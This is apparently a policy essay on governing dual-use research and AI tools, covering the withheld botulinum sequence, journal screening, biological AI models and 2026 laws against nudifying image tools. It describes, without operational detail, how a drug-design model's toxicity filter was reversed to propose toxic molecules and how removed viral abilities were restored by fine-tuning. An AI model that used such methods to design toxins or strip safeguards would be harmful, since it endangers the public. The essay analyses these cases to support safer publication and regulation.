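Enemark thinks governments need an alternative to banning a paper or allowing it in full. He proposes a "permit for targeted export", under which a scientist could send the complete findings to a list of approved recipients. The journal's reviewers could confirm the quality of the work, and the government would pay for the transfer. The licence for the WHO meeting suggests Dutch officials could already approve something similar, at least for a short event. Scientists would have less reason to want this permit, since a paper that only a few dozen people may read does little for a career. Each additional recipient would also make a leak more likely, as Meta found with LLaMA.

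### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, a year after the flu papers came out, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about a botulinum toxin without the toxin's gene sequence. Scientists at the California Department of Public Health wrote the papers after studying bacteria from an infant with botulism. They believed that the bacteria made a new type of the toxin, and no antitoxin was known to work well against it. After consulting federal agencies, they decided to withhold the sequence until an effective treatment was available.

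It was an easier case than H5N1. The authors wanted to withhold the sequence and could separate it from the rest of the paper, and doctors could understand the warning without it. There was also a clear condition for releasing it. Within about two years, federal scientists had published the sequence. They had also shown that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it, which removed the main reason for secrecy.

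However, withholding the sequence kept most laboratories from comparing it with those of known toxins, which is an obvious way to find out how new a toxin is. The secrecy may therefore have prolonged the alarm that justified it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2014), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, describe the general problem for journals as a conflict between free access to data and the need to prevent misuse. Paul Keim and Michael Osterholm, who co-wrote the paper, had served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute.

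A journal cannot recall a sequence after publishing it, so it makes sense to withhold a detail for a while when its danger is uncertain, provided that somebody says what evidence would end the delay. A host cannot recall published model weights either, so a machine learning researcher could publish a paper at once and the weights later.

### How journals screen submissions

The American Society for Microbiology, one of the largest publishers in the field, has one of the more elaborate screening procedures. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, software searches every manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of select agents. Staff or editors also use a set of questions to assess each manuscript's potential for misuse. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.

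The software can easily find the name of a listed pathogen, but it will probably miss a dangerous technique demonstrated on a harmless microbe. The questions are therefore essential, and answering them requires someone who can imagine how a stranger might use the result.

Many editors have had little experience with dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* reports an early survey in which David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about twelve journals) had a written policy on such papers, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed one in the previous five years. The second figure may be too low, because an editor who doesn't recognise a dual-use paper won't report it. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another apparently thought it meant using two methods of peer review.

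Journals hardly ever reject a paper because of a risk they have noticed, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, which concerned the 1918 flu virus, the bird flus H5N1 and H7N1, and a horsepox virus made from synthetic DNA. In every case the reviewers eventually favoured publication. Instead of rejecting a paper, editors more often ask its authors to say more about their safety and security measures, and may print an editorial on the benefits of the work, but neither step makes the method less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

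Publishers rarely release totals for the papers they flag, change or refuse, so outsiders can't calculate how often screening makes a difference. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* similarly criticises the organisers of early risk reviews of research in general for explaining little in public about how the reviews worked. NeurIPS has been more open about its ethics reviews.

### Whether review at submission comes too late

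By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the modified virus exists and several people know how to make it. Some of them may have described it at a conference, as Fouchier did in Malta. The NSABB wrote in 2012 that institutions should identify such problems early in the research, not when a paper is ready for publication. ASM also wants someone to flag risky work "well before the time of publication", even though it offers its own screening as a model for other publishers.

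Authors can also avoid the journals' checks by posting a preprint, a version of the paper put online before peer review. *Preprinting Microbiology* argued that preprint servers needed dual-use policies and should publish them, since journals already had screening procedures. If a server has no such check, a journal's later request to delete a method achieves very little. If one journal refuses a paper, its author can also try another, unless the law forbids publication.

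Nobody counts the papers that scientists decide not to write, so it is hard to test whether late review deters people from writing dangerous ones, as its defenders could argue. But editors who almost never refuse a paper are unlikely to deter many authors. There is slightly better evidence that legal penalties deter disclosure. Fouchier applied for a licence after saying he wouldn't, and van der Bruggen recalls that he stopped discussing the disputed details while the matter was unresolved.

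A stronger defence is that a reviewer of a finished paper knows what the experiment found. Fouchier's team considered the risks when planning the project but, according to van der Bruggen, was still surprised when the virus became airborne. A committee reading the original proposal would have had to guess at the results, while the NSABB could ask how sick the ferrets became. Reviews before funding can't replace a review of the finished paper, although they can prevent some experiments that no later reviewer could undo.

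The botulinum case shows that removing a detail at this stage can work if the authors agree and few people have seen it, so the check needs to happen wherever the full text will first appear. A preprint server can hold a manuscript for a few days while a specialist reads it, but a journal that receives it a month later can only decide whether to print what others may already have downloaded.

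## Models that could help design toxins or viruses

Researchers who train AI models on biological or chemical data must decide, as the botulinum scientists did, whether to publish everything or hold part of it back. Their models predict how a molecule, protein or virus will behave, or propose new ones with properties the user wants. Most of these models are harmless, and many help people develop drugs and vaccines, but a few could also help someone design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous.

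### The toxic-molecule experiment

The best-known case began with a conference invitation. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a series of meetings between scientists and arms-control officials. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that the invitation alone often prompts speakers to consider how someone could misuse their work. One speaker in 2021 came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs.

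The company's software normally steers away from molecules it predicts to be toxic. Before the conference, its scientists reversed this filter. In under six hours the software generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. Nobody made or tested any of them. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the experiment in a 2022 article, "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", written with biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

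The four researchers decided what to publish. They reported what the software had done and how quickly, but withheld the operational detail. Two outside experts reviewed the article for the journal long after the experiment had ended. No official body had to approve it beforehand. NIH had helped to fund the company's software, but the US dual-use policies of the time did not cover a computer search for chemicals.

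Deciding whether to publish the list of molecules was easier than deciding whether to publish the ferret papers. Flu researchers had a use for the H5N1 mutations, but hardly anyone needed the list to understand the warning. Still, Urbina and colleagues admitted that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again.

Experts disagree more about how much the experiment matters than about what happened. Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, call it a wake-up call, but point out that anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to use a traditional one than to develop a new one. The security scholar Margaret Kosal adds in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making a predicted compound, and surviving the attempt, takes expertise and materials that software does not supply. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review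 of AI in cancer research, argues, rightly, it seems, that even if many of the predictions were wrong, the experiment showed how easily someone can turn a drug-design system towards harm.

Part of the reassurance has weakened since 2022. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group for the leading AI companies, warns that general AI agents may help people choose, run and interpret specialised biological tools. Such help lowers the skill someone needs at the computer, but they would still have to do the laboratory work that Kosal describes.

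The company's software was an ordinary drug-design tool until its owners changed its objective. This is a problem for anyone screening models, because a host that judged the software by its description and its maker's intentions would have had no reason to object.

Urbina and colleagues wanted makers of such models to keep them on their own servers, let outsiders send requests to them through an API, and share code and data only on request. They took OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 as a precedent. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, better ethics training for science students, and a code of conduct modelled on an existing one for chemists. All of these measures depended on companies and universities adopting them voluntarily.

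### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its makers trained it on genomes from across the living world, but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, and then published the weights. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the finished model did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. It kept its general abilities, and outside researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further.

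The exclusion therefore protects mainly against people who download the model and run it without modifying it. That protection may be worthwhile, since it places only a small burden on the developer. But the exclusion also makes the model less useful to virologists, because forecasting which variants a vaccine will miss requires the same ability as creating them.

Arc's researchers also had to decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some make their "best guess". *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* applies the idea of restricting data to chemistry, which has had far less attention than biology.

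Other makers keep their best model on a server. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe two examples:

- EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released only a smaller version, which its developers trained without certain viral data.
- Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, through an online service. Only people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

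Both companies have commercial as well as safety reasons for these arrangements. An applicant who proves to Google DeepMind that they hold a university post is probably not a competitor, but that proof is weaker evidence that they are harmless.

Microsoft's access restrictions were more clearly intended to prevent misuse. Its researchers had tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen customers' orders, and judged that some of their own data and tools could help people evade that screening. They published the study in *Science* and arranged tiered access to the sensitive material with an outside organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

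### How many models have a safeguard

Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 are among the few biological AI models with documented safeguards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that only 3.2% had any, whether a filter, a limit on access or a deliberate gap in the training data. More than half of those were general language models from the leading AI companies.

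Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had a safeguard. Roughly 11 of these had some safety training after the main training, six had filtered data, and one screened what users asked for or received. Epoch AI did not assess whether these safeguards worked.

An AI system extracted most of this information from published papers. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, but not every model for which the system found none. The reported share of models with safeguards is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

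The low figure is not alarming by itself, because a model that predicts how a cancer drug binds to its target may need no safeguard. It is more worrying that only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment. For nearly all the rest, nobody had recorded why a safeguard might be unnecessary. About 23% had open weights, and 3.8% were available only through an API.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 biological AI tools, selected 57 that represented the state of the art, and scored each on how much it could help someone intent on misuse and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as "Red", the group of highest concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

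*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Availability was part of the assessment, so openness may have helped put some of them in the Red group. The researchers chose the 57 tools they assessed for their advanced abilities, so the results don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are this risky.

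Someone who wants to misuse a model might want a list of the most dangerous ones. Epoch AI removed information on safeguards from its public database and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools, and it will publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

### Who would approve users

In 2025, scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed an appeal to keep AI from being used for harm such as developing biological weapons. They supported controls on data but did not endorse a particular scheme. Three detailed proposals followed in 2026, each aimed at a different stage of a model's life cycle.

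| Proposal | What it would control | Who would judge the hazard | Who would approve users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New data on pathogens | The researcher, then a committee applying a national board's rules | Whoever holds the data |
| Hanke and colleagues | Models before training | Reviewers at the university or company, and funders | Nobody directly, but reviewers could recommend restricted access |
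| Carter and Butchello | Finished models | The developer, with help from biosecurity experts | The developer, or the platform that hosts the model |

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. They sort models into four levels of risk and would fully open only the lowest. For the other three, users would have to show they are legitimate, with stricter checks at each level. A developer who offers a model through an API could check users less strictly than one who hands over the weights, because the developer can watch how people use it and keep any filters in place. More people could then use the model, including researchers outside well-known universities.

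Finding someone to run the server would be difficult. By Epoch AI's count, universities make the vast majority of published biological models, and a laboratory may have nobody to maintain a service after the student who built the model graduates. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. They leave the exact criteria for risk levels and legitimate users to later work. Jaime Yassif of NTI has said the organisation will next define the risk levels and develop a platform to demonstrate the approach.

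Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting access to data on pathogens before models are trained on it. They sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. Levels 1 to 3 would add requirements one at a time, starting with registration for managed access, then proof of identity, then approval for a particular use. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms.

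At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would bring their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check what leaves. If someone trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the operator would not let the weights out, so the control on data would also prevent the model from being published or hosted elsewhere.

This is the only one of the three proposals that would set up a new national authority, an independent Pathogen Data Board created by Congress to write the rules. Researchers would classify their projects before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would check each classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists. Bloomfield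 and colleagues chose this design partly because NIH's committees on access to human genetic data can take months to answer and their decisions are hard to appeal. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue for data controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*.

Pannu, who worked on both papers, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have such data, "but we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". But the proposal covers only new data, so everything already public would stay public. The levels also assume that a model must see a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit they still need to test this. If future models can gain that ability from more general data, the levels will have to change. The restrictions would also lift for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when health officials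 most need to share data. That seems unavoidable, but data released in an emergency would remain available after it ended.

The third proposal, in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), is to review a model's risks and benefits before anyone trains it. The review would apply if the developers can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, or if they plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4. Reviewers could recommend leaving out some data, restricting access or, as a last resort, not making the model.

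Hanke and colleagues argue that an early review suits biological models better than chatbots because scientists usually build a biological model for one purpose, which they know from the start. A company that trains a general chatbot may discover only afterwards that it can help with biology. The argument is weaker for a broad model such as Evo 2, whose makers can't list its uses in advance.

Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that experts interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently, that few people understand both AI and biosecurity, and that scientists who must request a review may fear losing time or funding. They suggest having two independent reviewers assess each case and recording the decisions anonymously in a registry, so that others can see how consistent the decisions are.

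### Computer-only research in the 2026 US policy

None of these proposals is in force, and Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements anywhere to reduce misuse of biological models. The US policy of July 2026, which bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens, did not change this. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify a dangerous agent, whether or not the idea came from a computer.

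The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group of agencies that will "monitor advancements" where AI meets biology. The group has no stated power to review a model or stop its release and, unlike the panel on pathogen research, no deadline for starting. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's role by describing it as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop AI.

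The government's 2024 policy recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous new pathogen or toxin. The policy that replaced it dropped this recommendation. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the 2024 policy never had time to become routine.

A researcher at an American university might fine-tune an open DNA model on pathogen data to help vaccine designers, and plan to publish the weights. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so a university that receives federal life-science money has to check the project against the policy's categories. But both restricted categories cover only "research with a biological agent". The policy defines an agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one, and on an ordinary reading a data file is none of these. The researcher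 could honestly answer that the project falls outside both categories, and the university's review committee would never see it.

The policy doesn't easily extend to work without an agent, but some passages could support reading it that way. The harms it covers can include an "information hazard", and investigators must consider "informational" risks, although these passages describe the possible consequences of work with an agent. Research that is "not prohibited" may still need review, since potential dangerous gain-of-function research may go ahead only after a review. A cautious university could therefore send the project to its committee. The agencies could settle the question in their guidance to universities.

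Even then, the committee might struggle, because nobody on it has to understand AI. The national panel's required fields of expertise don't include AI either, although the panel may add other specialists.

The government's choice to wait for the laboratory stage is defensible. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a broad rule would delay many harmless models. Most people who want to build a designed sequence also have to order the DNA, and those orders could be screened before any laboratory work begins. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, leading scientists and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make this screening mandatory.

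But a laboratory check applies to the person doing the experiment, who may not be the person who published the model. Zakaria counts developers of leading tools in 24 countries, and someone planning an attack will not apply for a federal grant. If the vaccine researcher publishes the weights, the policy gives an American committee no later chance to limit who has them.

Hanke and colleagues propose a scheme in which a researcher's choice of data would be enough to trigger a review before training. The university would still rely on the researcher to report that choice, and because the reviews would be voluntary at first, a researcher who didn't report it would not be breaking any rule.

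## What the law forbids and whom it binds

Hanke and colleagues found no binding rules against the misuse of biological models, but in 2026 both the EU and the UK banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people. A US federal law forbids people to publish such images but doesn't cover the tools.

### The EU's tests

The EU's ban is in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which mostly simplifies or postpones parts of the AI Act. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

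Under the ban, nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

On its own, this wording would outlaw almost any capable image generator, so the legislators narrowed it. A provider, meaning someone who develops a system and releases it under their own name, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

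- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Gorwa and Veale described intended use and likely use as alternative tests for a host. The EU applies both, so the maker of a system that undresses people on request can no longer escape the ban by describing it blandly. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* points out that the ban also covers general-purpose systems, not just purpose-built nudifying apps. That matters because seven of the nine leading image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face undressed a person on a plain request in AI Forensics' July audit.

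The law's recitals, which explain its articles, give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also account for people who will try to get around it.

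The AI Act excuses free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from its prohibitions. The European Parliament and Council did make one allowance for open-source developers. When people get around a safeguard, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, the safeguards in the first release matter most.

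It is unclear what counts as a significant technical modification. Training a model for several days on new pictures presumably does. Loading an adapter that somebody else trained may take a user only a minute, yet it can change the model's behaviour just as much. Makers of general image models will have to worry about other people's adapters if regulators judge a modification by the user's effort, but not if they judge it by how much the model changes.

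Consent has to come from the person in the picture. A system intended for making nude images of real people, such as one for adult performers, needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had called for mandatory consent requests whenever a system depicts a real person. The ban does not cover cartoons, images of people who don't exist, or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

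Testing whether a system can produce CSAM is particularly difficult, because producing it is normally a crime even in a test. The recitals permit red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to check that it complies with the ban. But this depends on a defence in national law, so a test that is legal in one member state may not be in another. The recitals have no matching passage for NCII, but testers can use pictures of consenting volunteers or of people who don't exist.

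### Bare weights, adapters and Spaces

The ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. Under the Act's original recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Read literally, the ban therefore doesn't cover weights released without such components. The strongest counterargument is that legislators mentioned open-source releases when they described providers' duties, which would make little sense if a downloadable release could never be a system.

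| What or who | Does the ban apply? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Bare weights | Probably not | Whether weights published with the code to run them are a system |
| Adapter | Probably not by itself | Whether an adapter supplied with a base model and instructions is a system |
| Space | Yes, if it is meant for sexual fakes, or makes them readily and lacks safeguards | Whether a hobbyist's free demo is on the market or in service |
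| Uploader | Yes, if the upload is a system and the uploader is its provider | The same two questions |
| Host | Not clearly | Whether running a Space for its author makes the host a provider too |

The uploader's motives matter because the AI Act defines supplying a system on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. This covers a start-up's free demo but may not cover an undressing Space that somebody uploads for fun under a false name. A regulator could argue that this person has put the system into service, which the Act does not expressly tie to commerce. The uploader's location makes no difference, since the Act covers providers outside the EU who supply systems there, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

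The ban on use applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses a nudification app at home to make a nude image of a classmate is therefore apparently not covered, although the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* states that nobody may use such systems in the EU. Other laws may cover this. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states by June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and share them publicly.

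National authorities will handle most Spaces. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the final version could still settle some of these questions.

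### The first morning of the ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifying websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December, when Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) checked them for *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an article in Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

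Their main concession to the law seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. This is very weak evidence, because the user is usually not the person in the picture. It seems unlikely to meet the requirement to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

Mantzarlis and Shultz also gave ten sites a lifelike AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't strictly prove that any site broke the law, since the person did not exist. A site could claim it would have stopped a real photograph, although it would need some way to tell the difference. The journalists want regulators either to see how the sites process uploads or to create a legal way to test them with real photographs that people donate.

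The sites were still up on the first morning, but this is little evidence of whether the ban will work, because regulators need time to investigate. The check also found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A regulator could close those two sites without affecting the weights, and someone else could build a new site on the same weights the next day.

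### What a host must do after a notice

The host's obligations come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA). A host is not liable for illegal content that users store with it as long as it doesn't know about the content. Once the host knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access. Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

A notice from a user counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. That should be easy for a Space whose title offers to undress women. It is harder for an adapter, because the host would first have to decide whether a file that does nothing by itself is a banned "system", and lawyers can't yet answer that question with confidence.

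The student who finds an adapter trained on her photographs may do better with another law. The DSA treats anything that breaks EU or national law as illegal content, and the classmate probably violated data-protection law when he used and published her pictures this way. The European Parliament and Council also left intact national remedies for violations of image rights, privacy and dignity. She could cite these laws in her notice without having to settle what counts as a system.

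The DSA also limits how hosts remove content. A platform must give reasons for its decisions, hear complaints, and not leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. It must suspend people who keep posting obviously illegal content, and stop processing notices from people who keep sending obviously unfounded ones. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from most of these duties, but they must still give reasons. Hugging Face is too big for that exemption, but a small model host might qualify.

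The heaviest duties fall on platforms that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess whether their service contributes to serious risks such as gender-based violence, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

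Hugging Face does not appear to be among them. That is a large gap, because the duty to assess risks is the only part of the DSA that would push a host to look for harmful models before anyone complains. On the day the ban began, the European Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifying apps from spreading, but it announced no such request to Hugging Face.

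### The French referral

In July, as Loupia reported, Sarah El Haïry referred the AI Forensics findings to the Commission, Arcom and Pharos. By early December none of the three seemed to have announced an investigation, a penalty or a decision to drop the matter.

Arcom, the French media regulator, enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against platforms established in France, which probably include Hugging Face because of its Paris office. Arcom could examine how the company handles notices, but it can't require the risk assessments that the DSA demands only of the largest platforms. Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content, can refer a suspected crime to investigators. The European Commission could act directly against a platform only if it had designated that platform as very large.

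El Haïry made her referral four months before the ban applied, when it would have been hard to name a law that an unfiltered image editor broke. A complaint about the same Spaces would be stronger today, if they are still online and still lack safeguards.

### British offences for makers and suppliers

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* avoids the EU's trouble with the word "system" by using "thing" instead. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use in creating fake intimate images, or in "facilitating" their creation. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which plainly covers weights and adapters as well as Spaces.

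The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. When Hanson and Levitt proposed the clause in February, they described it as a ban on nudification tools (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker made or supplied the thing for this use. They don't have to prove what the maker was thinking. The adapter trained on the student's photographs would almost certainly meet this test if its page showed nude samples. A general image editor probably would not, even without a filter, unless its maker hinted at the use. So the British offence covers more kinds of file than the EU ban but fewer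 general-purpose products.

An accused person has a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. Others with a defence include people who acted to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence services, and staff of Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Academic researchers have no defence of their own, so someone who makes a nudifying model to train a detector would have to argue that this helps to prevent crime. That argument sounds plausible, but the researcher would bear the burden of proof.

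A host is exempt if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it knows. If the host knowingly leaves the file up, any director or manager who consented can also face prosecution. The exemption covers "storing information provided by a user". Hugging Face does more than store a Space when it runs one on its own machines, so it is uncertain whether the exemption applies. A similar question could arise under the DSA, which also ties its protection to storage.

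The offence covers acts in England and Wales, and acts abroad by UK nationals and by organisations incorporated in the UK. An uploader in another country could therefore be hard to prosecute, so the threat to the host may matter more in practice.

Another, stricter part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime even to possess a tool made or adapted to create CSAM, as well as to make or supply one. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. People who download such a model therefore commit the offence too, unless they did not know and had no cause to suspect what it was. Hosts have the same exemption as for nudifying tools.

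Parliament has passed this offence, but it had not come into force by late July 2026, and the official text gave no start date. Until then, prosecutors have to rely on older laws about the images themselves.

Such strict rules would also stop honest developers from checking their own models, so the British government created a route for approved testing. Ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. This gives testers more certainty than the EU's recital, which refers back to whatever defence a member state has. But an independent researcher, or a small group like AI Forensics, has to persuade ministers first.

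### American law on images and platforms

The main federal law in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of a real person without consent, including an AI-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

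Since May 2026, platforms for user-generated content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

The Act doesn't mention the tools. If Hugging Face counts as a covered platform, the student could make it delete the nude samples on the adapter's page within two days. She could not use the Act to make it delete the adapter, and anybody could keep using the adapter to generate new pictures of her. Each person who published one would commit a crime, but she would have to find the pictures first. Federal law on CSAM similarly covers realistic AI-made sexual images of children and the possession of illegal training data, but contains no separate offence of publishing a model that can make such images.

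Victims would also struggle to sue the host. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A stored model seems to count as such information, since an outsider made and uploaded it. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers an image that a Space generates on the host's hardware, because the host's machines helped create it. Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, but a prosecutor would still need a criminal law that covers supplying the model.

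### The 2024 decision on open weights

The US government considered restricting weights directly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful general-purpose open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it against set thresholds, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

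The agency based this on marginal risk, the comparison Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. The order mainly concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters. GPT-4chan has about six billion and an adapter has far fewer, so restrictions on models that large would not have covered most of the deliberately harmful models on Hugging Face.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would withdraw the controls, before companies had to comply. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged developers to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. The federal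 government does not appear to have restricted open weights since then. Federal policy therefore still matches the main conclusion of the 2024 decision made under Biden's order, though the White House has been more enthusiastic about open models than the agency was.

### Free expression and over-removal

Any rule against a model also affects people who would have used it lawfully. The European Parliament and Council accept that their ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They argue that this is justified because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows anything done with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards for systems that have another purpose.

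This argument is convincing for apps that exist to undress people, but less so for a small developer with a general image model, who has to guess which safeguards a regulator will accept and risks a very large fine for guessing wrong. The easiest response is to block all nudity. The ban expressly permits artistic nudes of people who don't exist, but a developer worried about fines has little reason to let the model make them. Final guidelines with examples of adequate safeguards for open models would help more than another assurance that the ban is proportionate.

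Hosts have a similar incentive, because ignoring a valid notice may make them liable, while removing a lawful model usually loses them only a non-paying user. The DSA counters this by requiring platforms to give reasons for their decisions and hear complaints, and through its rule against people who persistently send unfounded notices.

The Take It Down Act has fewer protections for lawful images. Before it passed, digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would use the 48-hour deadline to get lawful images removed, because platforms would not have time to check them. The Act requires a signed request and a statement of good faith. It exempts matters of public concern from the crime of publishing images of adults, but not from the removal process. It also gives uploaders no right to contest a request and protects platforms that remove lawful images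 in good faith. The critics seem to be right about the incentives, but that doesn't establish how often platforms remove lawful images. The FTC could find out by requiring platforms to report their numbers.

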